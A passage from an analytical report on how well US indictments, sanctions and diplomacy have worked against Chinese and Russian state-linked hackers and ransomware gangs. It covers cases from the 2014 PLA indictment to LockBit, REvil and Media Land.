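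Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, two scholars whom Keitner cites, called the long indictment "exceptionally detailed" but observed that it contained little of the technical evidence for who was behind the break-ins.

China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues the same day, as Tandon reported in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* (2014). The suspension ended China's participation in a bilateral working group on cybersecurity. A foreign ministry spokesman said the charges were based on "deliberately fabricated facts" and accused the United States of large-scale hacking and wiretapping. China could support this accusation with the American surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, had exposed the year before. According to Segal, in *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2014*, pressure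 on American technology companies in China also grew, though partly because of Snowden. In June 2014 a Chinese vice foreign minister, Li Baodong, rejected the distinction between acceptable and unacceptable spying as a double standard.

### The agreement of September 2015

Goldsmith had offered a charitable explanation the day after the charges became public. He argued that by starting a diplomatic quarrel, the United States had shown it would accept harm to its own interests to stop the theft, and might accept more later. This could work only if the United States kept escalating, which he doubted it would do.

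In April 2015 the Obama administration created the power to sanction foreigners for malicious hacking. Webster (2020) recounts in *What Exactly Do the New PLA Indictments Accomplish?* that Chinese officials came to fear the United States would use the new sanctions against China and embarrass Xi Jinping around his state visit that September. A senior Chinese security official flew to Washington for intense meetings. During the visit, Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give its companies a competitive advantage.

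This changed China's public position, since Li had dismissed the same distinction fifteen months earlier. The G20 group of large economies endorsed the rule later that year. But the agreement was not legally binding, and Xi gave up little by promising that China would not do something his government denied ever having done. It also left both countries free to spy on each other for national security.

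Many people gave the indictment some of the credit. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in November 2015 that the charges had "an amazing effect in China". Webster's chronology suggests that the threat of sanctions mattered more. The charges alone had led China to walk out of the talks, and it made the promise only when it faced an economic penalty and a spoiled state visit. Still, the charges probably helped make the threat believable, because they showed the United States could identify the hackers and was willing to offend China.

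### The measured fall in hacking

The best-known measurement of what followed is in *Red Line Drawn*, a June 2016 report by the American security company FireEye. The company tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. According to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*, FireEye counted 262 break-ins between early 2013 and June 2016, with more than 70 in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that break-ins had fallen by 90 per cent in two years and that private security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its promise.

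The fall began in mid-2014, soon after the indictment, and almost half of it came before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have caused all of it. According to a post on the legal website Lawfare, however, FireEye's monthly count had dropped below ten by the autumn of 2015, a few months after it stood at 40. That drop coincided with the threat of sanctions and Xi's visit, and it is the best reason to think that American pressure had some effect.

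These numbers have several limitations. FireEye drew partly on investigations that its subsidiary Mandiant did for clients, so it could have missed break-ins elsewhere. It could count only detected intrusions, so hackers who learned to hide better would have looked the same as hackers who had stopped. The total covered public bodies as well as companies, and traditional spying as well as commercial theft, although Xi had promised to stop only commercial theft. Lawfare points out that FireEye still found Chinese groups inside semiconductor and other high-technology companies in late 2015 and 2016.

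According to SC Magazine's summary, FireEye attributed the decline in Chinese cyber espionage to a combination of political and military changes inside China, greater publicity about Chinese hacking, the indictment, and the threat of sanctions. It did not credit the indictment or the agreement alone. Will Glass, a FireEye analyst, told FCW (*Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says*, 2016) that China was "recalculating" how to use hacking, not giving it up.

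The changes inside China deserve considerable weight. Xi was running an anti-corruption campaign and bringing the country's hackers under tighter control. A 2019 report by GBH, an American public broadcaster, suggested that military hackers had been stealing for private clients in their spare time. If so, Xi's reforms may have stopped them. He would have had his own reasons to do so, since officers who sell state capabilities on the side are a problem for any government. The reforms also moved more of the hacking from the military to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

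Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, favour the crackdown on freelancers and better concealment as explanations. Both may be right, but neither easily explains why so much of the decline came in the few months around Xi's visit. A reasonable guess is that Xi's reforms were already reducing the hacking and that American pressure gave him a reason to speed them up. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much each contributed.

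Commercial theft did not stop, and it later grew again. In 2017 the U.S. Department of Justice charged three employees of a Chinese security company with hacking three businesses. Prosecutors alleged that they had stolen trade secrets from one of the businesses between December 2015 and March 2016, starting less than three months after the promise. Before bringing charges, the United States had asked the Chinese government for help and received "no meaningful response". By late 2018, according to Goldsmith and Williams, American officials were reporting that Chinese commercial theft was at full strength, though they might have become better at detecting it. GBH noted that China might not regard some of the new hacking as covered by the agreement.

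### From APT10 to i-Soon

In December 2018 the United States openly accused China of breaking its 2015 commitment (The Hacker News, 2018) as it announced charges against Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, alleged members of a hacking group that security researchers call APT10. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, the two men worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with the Ministry of State Security's bureau there.

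The group allegedly targeted managed service providers, companies that run other organisations' computer systems remotely. The hackers broke into a provider, stole its administrators' passwords and used them to enter its clients' networks. This gave them access to companies in at least 12 countries. They moved stolen files through another client's computers before sending the files to their own. In an earlier campaign the group had allegedly hacked more than 45 technology companies and American government agencies, and it also took personal data on more than 100,000 members of the US Navy.

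Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued supporting statements within a day or so, but the United States did not impose sanctions. The Washington Post reported that the administration had considered sanctions but that the treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, blocked them because he feared they would derail trade talks. Years later the United States reportedly halted sanctions over another Chinese hacking campaign, Salt Typhoon. Goldsmith's condition in 2014 was that the United States must keep raising the stakes, but by 2018 it was no longer doing so with sanctions, the tool that had apparently worked in 2015.

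The next major case again involved the Chinese military but had little to do with the 2015 promise. In February 2020 prosecutors charged four members of the PLA's 54th Research Institute over the 2017 theft of personal data on about 145 million Americans from Equifax, a credit-reporting company. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud*, the hackers entered through a flaw in the software behind Equifax's consumer-dispute website, spent several weeks studying the company's databases and ran about 9,000 queries. They routed their traffic through 34 servers in nearly 20 countries and wiped log files daily.

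American investigators did impressive work to reconstruct the Equifax hack, but why prosecutors called it economic espionage is less clear. Webster points out that they had to treat consumers' personal details and the layout of Equifax's databases as trade secrets, and he could not see what a Chinese company would gain from either. Such data would be more useful to an intelligence service looking for American officials to recruit or blackmail, and the 2015 agreement allowed that kind of spying. After China stole 22 million American personnel files in 2015, James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, said, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did." A Chinese official could fairly have questioned whether the Equifax hackers broke any rule that American spies observed.

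In another case that year, two hackers worked with a provincial branch of the Ministry of State Security while also stealing for personal profit, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*. Their alleged targets included COVID-19 research.

In March 2024 prosecutors charged seven men over their alleged roles in APT31, a hacking group they tied to the ministry's branch in Hubei province. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions* describes more than 10,000 emails that appeared to come from news outlets or journalists. Opening one sent the hackers the recipient's location and device details, which they allegedly used to plan more targeted attacks, including on home routers. Prosecutors said the group also stole trade secrets and that its targets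 included White House staff, senators' spouses, Hong Kong democracy activists and 43 accounts in the British parliament. The Treasury sanctioned two of the seven on the same day, and the State Department offered up to $10 million for information. Britain published its own accusation.

A year later the Justice Department charged twelve people and described a commercial market for hacking. Eight worked for i-Soon, a nominally private company, and two were officers of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police. According to the department's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* (2025), i-Soon sold or tried to sell stolen data to at least 43 police and state security bureaus. Its price was about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Sometimes an agency ordered the work, and sometimes i-Soon hacked a victim first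 and looked for a buyer afterwards.

The remaining two defendants, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, allegedly hacked for profit as part of a group called APT27, and Zhou sold some of the data through i-Soon. Prosecutors linked Yin to a break-in at the US Treasury in late 2024. The Treasury sanctioned both men and Zhou's company, and the FBI obtained warrants to seize servers and web addresses the pair had used, as well as i-Soon's main web address. The seizures did not need China's cooperation and deprived the hackers of equipment, though they could rent more.

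The five main cases named 30 people, and the Justice Department did not announce an arrest with any of them.

| Case | Charges made public | Defendants | Alleged state link | Court appearances or whereabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 61398 | May 2014 | 5 | PLA | None had appeared in a US court by June 2016 |
| APT10 | December 2018 | 2 | Ministry of State Security | Living in China when charged |
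| Equifax | February 2020 | 4 | PLA | Presumed to be in China when charged |
| APT31 | March 2024 | 7 | Ministry of State Security | Believed to be in China when charged |
| i-Soon and APT27 | March 2025 | 12 | Ministries of Public Security and State Security | At large when charged |

The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* is the source for the first case. American prosecutors have had more success against Xu Yanjun and Xu Zewei, whom police arrested after they travelled to Europe.

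The defendants' employers offer some support for the theory that Chinese hacking moved from soldiers to contractors after 2014. Using contractors makes it easier for a government to deny involvement, and prosecutors said in 2025 that China used them for this reason. But APT10 had allegedly been hacking since 2006, so contractors were not new, and the Equifax case shows that the military had not stopped hacking. The charges also cover only people whom American investigators could identify.

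### Have the indictments failed?

Goldsmith and Williams call the policy "a magnificent failure", at least on the public record. They judge it mainly by whether it deterred China from stealing commercial secrets, and they argue that China had no reason to stop. An indictment embarrasses a few people and limits their travel, while the stolen secrets may be worth billions of dollars. They add that publishing a long list of thefts without punishing anyone shows weakness and could encourage other countries to steal secrets too.

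The later record supports Goldsmith and Williams on the first point, since much of the hacking that prosecutors described in 2024 and 2025 took place after their article appeared. Their argument that indictments advertise weakness is plausible, but they do not identify any attack that an indictment encouraged. Their test is also demanding. They fault China for never coming close to stopping, but if American pressure had halved commercial theft for two years, the victims would have benefited greatly.

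John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's National Security Division when it brought the first case, has defended the indictments more modestly. In *Assistant Attorney General for National Security John Carlin Speaks* (2014), he presented the indictment as one of the available legal tools. He later compared the charges to "a giant 'no trespass' sign". In the GBH report he said the charges gave companies and allies credible facts, which might make firms more careful about doing business in China. But he said changing China's behaviour would require a larger strategy that included sanctions.

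Carlin therefore measures success by whether an indictment informs potential victims and prepares the way for stronger action. The case for informing victims is fairly convincing, since a company that reads how hackers broke into its competitors' systems can check its own. Stronger action depended on governments that were often unwilling to take it. When GBH published its report in 2019, the Treasury had still not used its sanctions power against China over industrial hacking.

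Maurer and Hinck think both sides pay too much attention to deterrence. By their count, the Justice Department brought 24 cases against 93 foreigners for state-linked hacking or online influence operations between 2013 and May 2019. They list other possible benefits, such as reassuring victims, supporting sanctions, building international rules and disrupting hackers' work. They are especially hopeful about disruption, because a freelancer who wants to travel may decide that working for a foreign intelligence service is too risky. This argument applies better to i-Soon's employees than to career PLA officers, who probably never planned to visit the United States.

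Because indictments have so many possible benefits, however, almost any indictment can count as a partial success. Maurer and Hinck admit that it is hard to know whether hackers have quit, partly because few people have followed up on the defendants who remain abroad and partly because evidence of disruption may be classified. They also expect diminishing returns as foreign governments learn to plan for the charges, and they urge the Justice Department not to exaggerate what the cases achieve.

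Keitner thinks the most important audience for indictments may be America's allies and its own public. She doubts that public shaming much affects the accused governments. She measures success by whether other countries accept the accusation, join in condemning the conduct and share information about future attacks. Her example is the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. Many people doubted the FBI when it blamed North Korea, but she believes that detailed charges against a named North Korean hacker in 2018 settled the matter.

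The policy does best by this standard, as the allied statements on APT10 and APT31 show. It is also the easiest standard to meet, because the United States can persuade Britain and Australia without changing anything in China. Williams takes a more cynical view in *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers*. He considers several possible purposes, including legal cover for American cyber operations inside China, and suggests that the charges may mainly show the American public that its government is "doing something".

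Indictments also risk retaliation. In 2014 Goldsmith warned that China could respond with charges against American officials, which would be just as hard to enforce. Maurer and Hinck worry more about arrests. They cite China's detention of Michael Kovrig, a Canadian, which observers widely saw as retaliation after Canada arrested the Chinese executive Meng Wanzhou at America's request. China can respond to an unenforceable indictment with a press conference, but it has much more reason to detain someone when a Chinese citizen is being held abroad.

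## Russian intelligence officers and ransomware operators under US indictment

The United States has also charged many hackers in Russia. Some are serving intelligence officers, some are criminals whom those officers hired, and others belong to gangs that extort companies. An officer who acted under orders could tell an American court who gave them, while an extortionist may know nothing that the Russian government needs to hide. If Russia shelters suspects mainly to protect state secrets, it should be more willing to give up the extortionists. Article 61 of its constitution bars it from extraditing its citizens, but it could try them at home.

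### Military intelligence officers

In July 2018 a grand jury in Washington charged twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over interference in the 2016 presidential election. The Justice Department's *Grand Jury Indicts 12 Russian Intelligence Officers for Hacking Offenses* accuses them of acting "in their official capacities". One GRU unit, 26165, allegedly sent deceptive emails to Hillary Clinton's campaign staff and volunteers to steal their passwords, and used the same method to enter the networks of two Democratic Party committees. It then worked with another unit, 74455, to publish stolen documents through a website called DCLeaks and an invented hacker called Guccifer 2.0.

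American investigators alleged that on 15 June 2016 the officers spent less than forty minutes using a Moscow server to look up English words and phrases. The phrases later appeared in Guccifer's first blog post, whose author claimed to be a lone Romanian. Investigators also found that the bitcoin-mining operation that funded DCLeaks had paid for servers used in the deceptive emails. The indictment did not allege that the hacking changed the vote count.

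In October 2020 a grand jury in Pittsburgh charged six officers of Unit 74455 over a much more destructive series of attacks. According to the Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, they attacked Ukraine's power grid, the French elections of 2017 and the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. They also allegedly targeted the chemical-weapons inspectors and the British government laboratory investigating the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury.

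Their costliest attack was NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in June 2017. Just three of its victims, including a hospital network in Pennsylvania, lost nearly $1 billion in total. The hospitals lost their most important computer systems, including those for heart patients and surgery, for about a week.

One of the six, Anatoliy Kovalev, was also among the twelve officers charged in 2018. The first indictment had not visibly restrained his unit, which allegedly tried to break into the Georgian parliament's network and defaced Georgian websites in 2019. Russian state hacking continued after the second indictment too. In July 2026 Brett Leatherman, who ran the FBI's cyber division, said Russian targeting of the United States had increased over the previous year or so, after a lull that followed the 2022 invasion of Ukraine (Lyngaas, 2026, *US indicts Russians alleged to be at center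 of major cybercrime network*). The timing of the lull suggests that Russian hackers were busy with the war rather than deterred by American charges.

Moscow has very strong reasons not to surrender any of these officers. Extraditing one would amount to admitting operations that Russia denies and would give American prosecutors a witness who knew the GRU's methods and chain of command. Other officers would also learn that the state might hand them over for carrying out its orders.

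### Putin's offer in Helsinki

A few days after the 2018 charges became public, Vladimir Putin met Donald Trump in Helsinki, where a reporter asked Putin whether he would consider extraditing the twelve officers. According to the White House transcript, Putin instead proposed using a 1999 treaty under which the two countries help each other with criminal cases. Robert Mueller, the special counsel investigating the election interference, could send a formal request, he said, and Russian law enforcement would question the officers and send Mueller the results. Putin added that Mueller's team could attend the questioning in Russia.

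In return, he wanted the United States to question American officials, including intelligence officers, whom Russia suspected of crimes on its territory, with Russian investigators present. He brought up Bill Browder, an investor and longtime opponent of his, and alleged that American intelligence officers had helped Browder's associates move money out of Russia. The Russians also wanted access to Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Moscow.

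Trump called this "an incredible offer". Two days later his press secretary said he was still considering it, while the State Department's spokeswoman dismissed it, according to Roll Call's *White House Says It Won’t Let Russia Interrogate Americans* (2018). The White House rejected the proposal on 19 July, shortly before the Senate voted 98 to 0 against making any current or former American official available for questioning by the Russian government.

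The offer would have given Mueller very little. Russian police would have questioned the officers, who could have denied everything and gone home. The GRU would have learned from the questions what Mueller most wanted to know. Putin did not promise to try the officers or hand them over, so accepting would have brought the case no closer to court.

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that if Russia could question an ambassador, it might next demand a soldier or an intelligence officer. Russia had much the same reason to protect its GRU officers. The American request was better founded, since a grand jury had found probable cause against the Russians, while the State Department did not stand by Russia's assertions about the Americans. But Putin had asked only for American authorities to question their own officials, and the Senate would not accept even that. Neither country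 would have agreed to a bargain that required it to surrender its officers.

### Should governments charge foreign officers at all?

Some American lawyers think their government should stop charging foreign state hackers. A 2020 article in Just Security, a website on national security law, argues that the United States should disrupt these hackers' work instead and reserve criminal charges for hackers who work for themselves.

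The article argues that hacking on a government's orders should be treated like armed force in war, where other countries hold the state responsible and do not charge individual enemy soldiers with murder. The United States also employs many hackers, and every foreign officer it charges makes it easier for another country to charge American hackers. Once charges are routine, outsiders may also take a decision not to indict as a sign that investigators could not identify the attacker.

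The practical argument is that other measures can achieve most of what an indictment does, and faster. A government can name hackers in a press release and impose sanctions without spending years on a criminal case, and it can reveal much less about how it found them. In the GRU case, the details about the Moscow server gave Russian intelligence a useful hint about what the Americans could see.

Just Security recommends a sustained campaign against the hackers' operations instead of charges. Its examples include an operation in which US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, temporarily cut off internet access for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran online influence campaigns. It also recommends sanctions on senior officials who can change policy. According to the article, such a campaign could damage bystanders' computers or start a cycle of retaliation, but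 doing too little is riskier.

Supporters of indictments reply that prosecutors and Cyber Command can both act against the same hackers, although a published indictment may warn the hackers that someone is watching. Charges also carry a threat of arrest that a press release cannot, a point conceded in the article. The comparison with soldiers is weaker than it looks, because soldiers have legal protection for lawful acts in a war, and the United States was not at war with Russia when NotPetya disabled a hospital network in Pennsylvania.

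The Just Security article argues that the United States should generally stop charging state actors, including civilians who hack on a government's behalf. This is probably right for career GRU officers, who can avoid countries that might arrest them, but much less convincing for civilians. In the 2017 Yahoo case, the rule would have prevented charges against the only defendant the United States convicted.

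### Yahoo: intelligence officers and hired criminals

The Yahoo indictment charged two FSB officers, Dmitry Dokuchaev and his superior Igor Sushchin, along with two hackers who allegedly worked for them. Dokuchaev belonged to the FSB's Center 18, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo*. An American official said the officers' unit was the FBI's point of contact in Moscow for cybercrime investigations.

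Alexsey Belan, the more important of the two hackers, was already a fugitive. American grand juries had indicted him in 2012 and 2013 for hacking e-commerce companies. Police in a European country arrested him in June 2013, but he escaped to Russia before they could extradite him. The next month, Interpol issued a Red Notice asking member states, including Russia, to detain him, but the two FSB officers allegedly recruited him instead.

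In late 2014 Belan copied at least part of Yahoo's user database, which held information on more than 500 million accounts. The group used the data to forge cookies, the small files websites use to recognize users who have already logged in. This let it open at least 6,500 accounts without a password, including those of Russian journalists and of American and Russian officials. In *Hacking Charges Against Russian FSB Officers*, Grigsby called the hack "a pretty classic espionage operation".

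Belan also stole for himself, searching Yahoo users' messages for credit card and gift card numbers and taking the contacts from more than 30 million accounts for a spam campaign. Prosecutors alleged that the FSB officers gave him confidential information on how their agency identified hackers, which would have helped him avoid arrest.

Belan was an ordinary fugitive until the FSB hired him, which made him someone who could testify against its officers. In 2013 Russia could have detained him with little harm to its intelligence services, but a year later he knew whom the FSB was spying on and who had given him the work. Russia's motives for sheltering a criminal may therefore change over time, and an American request is much less likely to succeed once the security services have recruited him.

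The other hacker, Karim Baratov, lived in Canada and held Canadian and Kazakh citizenship, so Article 61 did not protect him. The officers paid him to break into accounts at Google and other email providers when their targets did not use Yahoo. Canadian police arrested him on 14 March 2017, a week after the United States asked them to. He pleaded guilty that November and admitted that Dokuchaev had asked him to hack at least 80 accounts, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. v. Dmitry Dokuchaev, et al*.

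Russia imprisoned Dokuchaev for treason, not for hacking Yahoo. It arrested him in December 2016, months before the American charges, and a military court sentenced him to six years in April 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Jails Last FSB Scandal Suspect for Treason* (2019). RFE/RL's *Former FSB Employee Jailed For Six Years In High-Profile Treason Case* confirms that he was the man named in the Yahoo indictment.

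The trials were closed, so the evidence remains unclear. Fox Business' *Russian security officer convicted of treason* cites Russian media reports that the case concerned information about an investigation of a Russian businessman, which Dokuchaev's boss, Sergei Mikhailov, and an executive at the security company Kaspersky had allegedly passed to an analyst with ties to the FBI. Mikhailov was sentenced to 22 years in prison. If those reports are accurate, Russia punished officers in its own cybercrime unit for helping American investigators, while Belan, whom the Americans had been seeking since 2012, stayed free. That would have given other Russian officials good reason to avoid the FBI.

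### Evil Corp and LockBit

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. Many gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. The developers often leave the attacks to affiliates, who get a share of each ransom. Russian-speaking gangs usually avoid victims in Russia, and some of their programs shut down on computers set to Russian. Russian police therefore get few complaints from their own citizens and have little reason to investigate the gangs.

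Western governments say Evil Corp, a criminal gang, had unusually close ties to the Russian state. In December 2019 American prosecutors charged its alleged leader, Maksim Yakubets, and an associate over malware that stole bank login details. The State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to Yakubets's capture, and the Treasury imposed sanctions on him and the gang. The Treasury said Yakubets was working for the FSB by 2017 and was later seeking a licence to handle classified Russian information.

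In October 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency said that before 2019 Russian intelligence services had asked Evil Corp to carry out cyberattacks and espionage against NATO countries. It also said Yakubets's father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, a former senior FSB officer, had used his influence to protect the gang after the American sanctions. No court has tested these claims, but they would explain why Yakubets was no easier to get into US custody than an intelligence officer.

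The sanctions damaged Evil Corp's business. American companies that paid the gang risked breaking the law, and firms that negotiate ransoms became reluctant to deal with it. Evil Corp responded by repeatedly changing its ransomware to hide who was behind the attacks. The National Crime Agency also identified one senior member as a LockBit affiliate. The gang had to share its profits and work under other names, but it kept extorting companies.

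LockBit was perhaps the world's most active ransomware group until British, American and other police seized its servers in February 2024. That May, American prosecutors charged a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, with creating and running it. They alleged that the group had attacked more than 2,500 victims and collected at least $500 million, of which Khoroshev received at least $100 million. The United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on him, and the State Department offered up to $10 million for information.

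The charges against Khoroshev described an ordinary criminal business and did not accuse him of working for the Russian government. Russia still announced no case against him in the months that followed, which suggests that it does not shelter hackers only to protect state secrets. It may have declined to prosecute because LockBit's victims were mostly foreign, a trial would have pleased a hostile government, and a skilled hacker might be useful later. Local officials may also take bribes. Nobody outside Russia can say which of these reasons mattered most.

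### The Media Land case

Prosecutors can also pursue companies that supply the gangs. In July 2026 the United States announced charges against three Russians and two St Petersburg companies, Media Land and ML.Cloud, over bulletproof hosting, which means renting servers to criminals and helping them avoid the police. According to the Justice Department's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes*, the companies served gangs that targeted 42 victims in 21 American states, with losses of more than $62 million.

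The Media Land defendants do not seem to have expected the Russian police to arrest them. Alexander Volosovik, the company's owner, allegedly advertised on criminal forums. Lyngaas reports that the company had an office in St Petersburg and that Russian business records show it was incorporated in 2015. When the US Treasury imposed sanctions, it published a photograph of another defendant, Kirill Zatolokin, holding a weapon and wearing a Media Land T-shirt.

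The grand jury had returned the indictment in December 2024, but prosecutors kept it sealed for nineteen months. Secrecy gives the police a chance to arrest suspects who travel without knowing about the charges. The defendants had less reason to feel safe after November 2025, when the United States announced sanctions on them together with Britain and Australia, according to Reuters' *US, UK and Australia sanction Russian cyber firms over ransomware links* (2025). Britain joined the American sanctions in full, while Australia targeted the two companies and two of the three people, according to the Australian government's *Sanctions imposed on Russian cybercrime service providers for malicious cyber activity* (2025). Paganini's *Coordinated sanctions hit Russian bulletproof hosting providers enabling top ransomware Ops* (2025) lists LockBit, BlackSuit and Play among the gangs that Media Land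 allegedly helped.

Eight months after the sanctions, Leatherman of the FBI told Lyngaas that the defendants were "likely still shielding criminal activity". The sanctions may have driven away Western customers and suppliers, but criminals who pay in cryptocurrency need not care whether the US has blacklisted a host. The FBI was also watching whether Media Land's customers moved to its competitors.

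Police may have more success seizing servers than arresting suspects. Media Land used servers in Finland, the Netherlands and the United States as well as in Russia and China, and friendly governments can seize those on their own territory. Seizures could interrupt attacks, though the gangs could rent other servers.

The United States may suspect that the Russian state was also involved. The July 2026 reward of up to $10 million is for information on the defendants' associates who have links to a foreign government, and on any such government's use of the two companies. But the charges name no Russian officials, and the reward suggests that the United States still needs more evidence.

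### Russia's arrests of REvil members

Russia came closest to meeting American demands in January 2022, when the FSB arrested members of the ransomware group REvil. The year before, the group had extorted $11 million from JBS, the world's largest meat company, and attacked up to 1,500 businesses through software made by Kaseya. President Joe Biden pressed Putin about ransomware at a summit in Geneva in June 2021, and told him by phone in July that the United States would take any necessary action to defend its people and infrastructure. The two governments also opened a channel for experts, which American officials used to pass on information about suspects in Russia.

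On 14 January 2022 the FSB announced that it had searched 25 addresses and identified 14 members of the group. It said it had acted on an American request and seized cash, cryptocurrency and 20 expensive cars. An American official said one of the detained men was responsible for the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which caused fuel shortages on the US east coast. Russia did not offer to extradite anyone, and Interfax quoted a source as saying that the country would not hand over its citizens.

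The REvil arrests were a real result of diplomatic pressure, but their timing makes Russia's motives hard to judge. REvil had gone offline the previous autumn after police hacked its servers, so Russia was giving up a group that was no longer much use to anyone. Russian troops were also gathering on Ukraine's border, and many observers thought Moscow wanted to show Washington what it would lose by imposing sanctions over Ukraine. That is plausible, but Biden had been asking for arrests for months, and Russia may have needed that long to prepare them.

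The cooperation lasted about six more weeks. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and in April a senior official on Russia's Security Council said the United States had closed the channel and withdrawn from the talks. With less American evidence available, the Russian case shrank. Eight men eventually faced trial, mainly for handling stolen payment card data, not for the attacks on JBS or Kaseya.

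In October 2024 a military court in St Petersburg sentenced four of the eight REvil defendants to between four and a half and six years in prison, and also convicted two of them of using malware. The other four pleaded guilty and received five-year sentences in June 2025, but were released because of the time they had already spent in detention. By comparison, an American court had sentenced a Ukrainian member of REvil, extradited from Poland, to more than thirteen years.

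### Prosecution in Russia as a substitute

Russia later prosecuted a better-known suspect, Mikhail Matveev, a hacker from Kaliningrad, with no publicly known American request. The United States had charged him in May 2023 over attacks with three kinds of ransomware, including one on the police department in Washington, DC, and offered up to $10 million for information about him. Matveev had his wanted poster printed on a T-shirt as a joke.

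In late 2024 Russian prosecutors sent a Kaliningrad court a case against a programmer accused of writing ransomware, whom the state news agency RIA Novosti identified as Matveev. The charge, creating malicious software, carries a sentence of up to four years. Matveev reportedly said he had paid two fines and lost some of his cryptocurrency.

Protecting the suspects from extradition is a weak explanation for these prosecutions. Article 61 already protected them inside Russia, so the FSB could have left them alone. Instead, the REvil defendants spent years in custody. A Russian conviction would not reliably protect them abroad either, especially if it concerned payment cards and the American charges concerned ransomware.

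The trials also did little justice to the victims. American companies did not get a public account of the attacks on them, and the courts punished the REvil defendants for lesser offences. Still, four of the defendants received substantial prison sentences, which is more than American prosecutors could have achieved while the men stayed in Russia. The REvil case counts as a partial trial in the host state, and Matveev's may too, if the court treated the charge seriously.

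The most convincing explanation for the timing of these cases is that the Russian government wants to control the gangs. The FSB arrested the REvil suspects when doing so was useful in relations with Washington, and Matveev had given interviews and mocked the FBI for years before the Russian authorities charged him. Selective arrests show other hackers that their safety depends on staying useful, or at least on not embarrassing the government. But this is an inference, because Russian officials have not explained why they chose these men and left others alone, and the local police may simply have wanted Matveev's money.

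The REvil case also shows that Russia loses much less by trying a hacker at home than by surrendering him. Sending a Russian hacker to the United States would breach Russia's constitution and let American agents question him about everyone he knew. At a Russian trial, the government can choose the charges, close the courtroom and keep the prisoner. The United States got arrests because Russia could make them and still control the suspects, and even this limited cooperation ended when relations between the two countries collapsed.

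### Have charges and sanctions reduced ransomware?

Ransom payments have fallen from their peak even though attacks have not declined. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023 and about $814 million in 2024, and it later raised the 2024 figure to about $890 million after finding more payments. Its estimate for 2025 was about $820 million, although the number of victims that gangs claimed on their websites rose by roughly half. These figures are uncertain because gangs exaggerate, many victims stay silent and investigators keep discovering new cryptocurrency wallets. In July 2026, Lyngaas gave only a rough total of hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

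Most of the 2024 drop in payments came in the second half of the year, after police seized LockBit's servers and governments named Khoroshev. Chainalysis estimated that payments to LockBit fell by almost 80 per cent from the first half to the second. The charges and sanctions probably contributed, because paying a group whose leader is under sanctions can be illegal, and affiliates had reason to fear that the police knew their names too. But the police had already taken the group's servers and damaged its reputation before Khoroshev was named, so the charges cannot explain the whole drop.

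Other causes were unrelated to LockBit. BlackCat, another large gang, closed in March 2024 after apparently cheating an affiliate out of his share of a $22 million ransom. Victims had also for years been growing less willing to pay. Coveware, a company that negotiates with gangs, found that 85 per cent of its clients paid in early 2019 and only about 25 per cent in late 2024. Some of that change came from better backups, and some from companies learning that criminals did not always delete stolen files after being paid.

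Americans reported more than $20 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, 26 per cent more than the year before, according to the Justice Department. Most of those losses were not from ransomware, so the increase is not evidence that the campaign against the gangs failed. Lyngaas credits police operations with seizing millions of dollars in cryptocurrency and with the arrest and extradition of prolific hackers. Italy extradited one of them, a Russian named Volkov, and an American court sentenced him (Justice Department, 2026). But Lyngaas also describes a Russian-speaking group that hired people to walk into major American law firms and plug in USB sticks. Such recruits risk arrest in the United States, while a gang's leaders can stay in Russia.

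## Arrests in other countries and the prisoner exchanges that followed

Russia and China can protect a suspect at home, but not when he travels. Another country can then arrest him at the request of the United States and extradite him. These arrests have brought several alleged state hackers and at least one serving intelligence officer before American courts. Russia and China have recovered some of the prisoners by exchanging them for foreigners in their own jails.

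### How a third-country arrest works

Prosecutors usually start by sealing the indictment, as they did in the Media Land case, because the suspect's own government may otherwise warn him. According to prosecutors' later court filings, American agents went to Moscow in May 2009 and gave the FSB evidence about Roman Seleznev, a Russian who sold stolen payment card numbers. A month later he announced online that he was closing his business, but he soon resumed it under other names. When a grand jury in Seattle indicted him in 2011, prosecutors sealed the charges.

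Investigators then need to know where the suspect is going and when. They may learn this from airline bookings, visa applications, emails or an informant. The suspect may also choose a country that has no extradition treaty with the United States, or one that wants to avoid a dispute with Russia or China.

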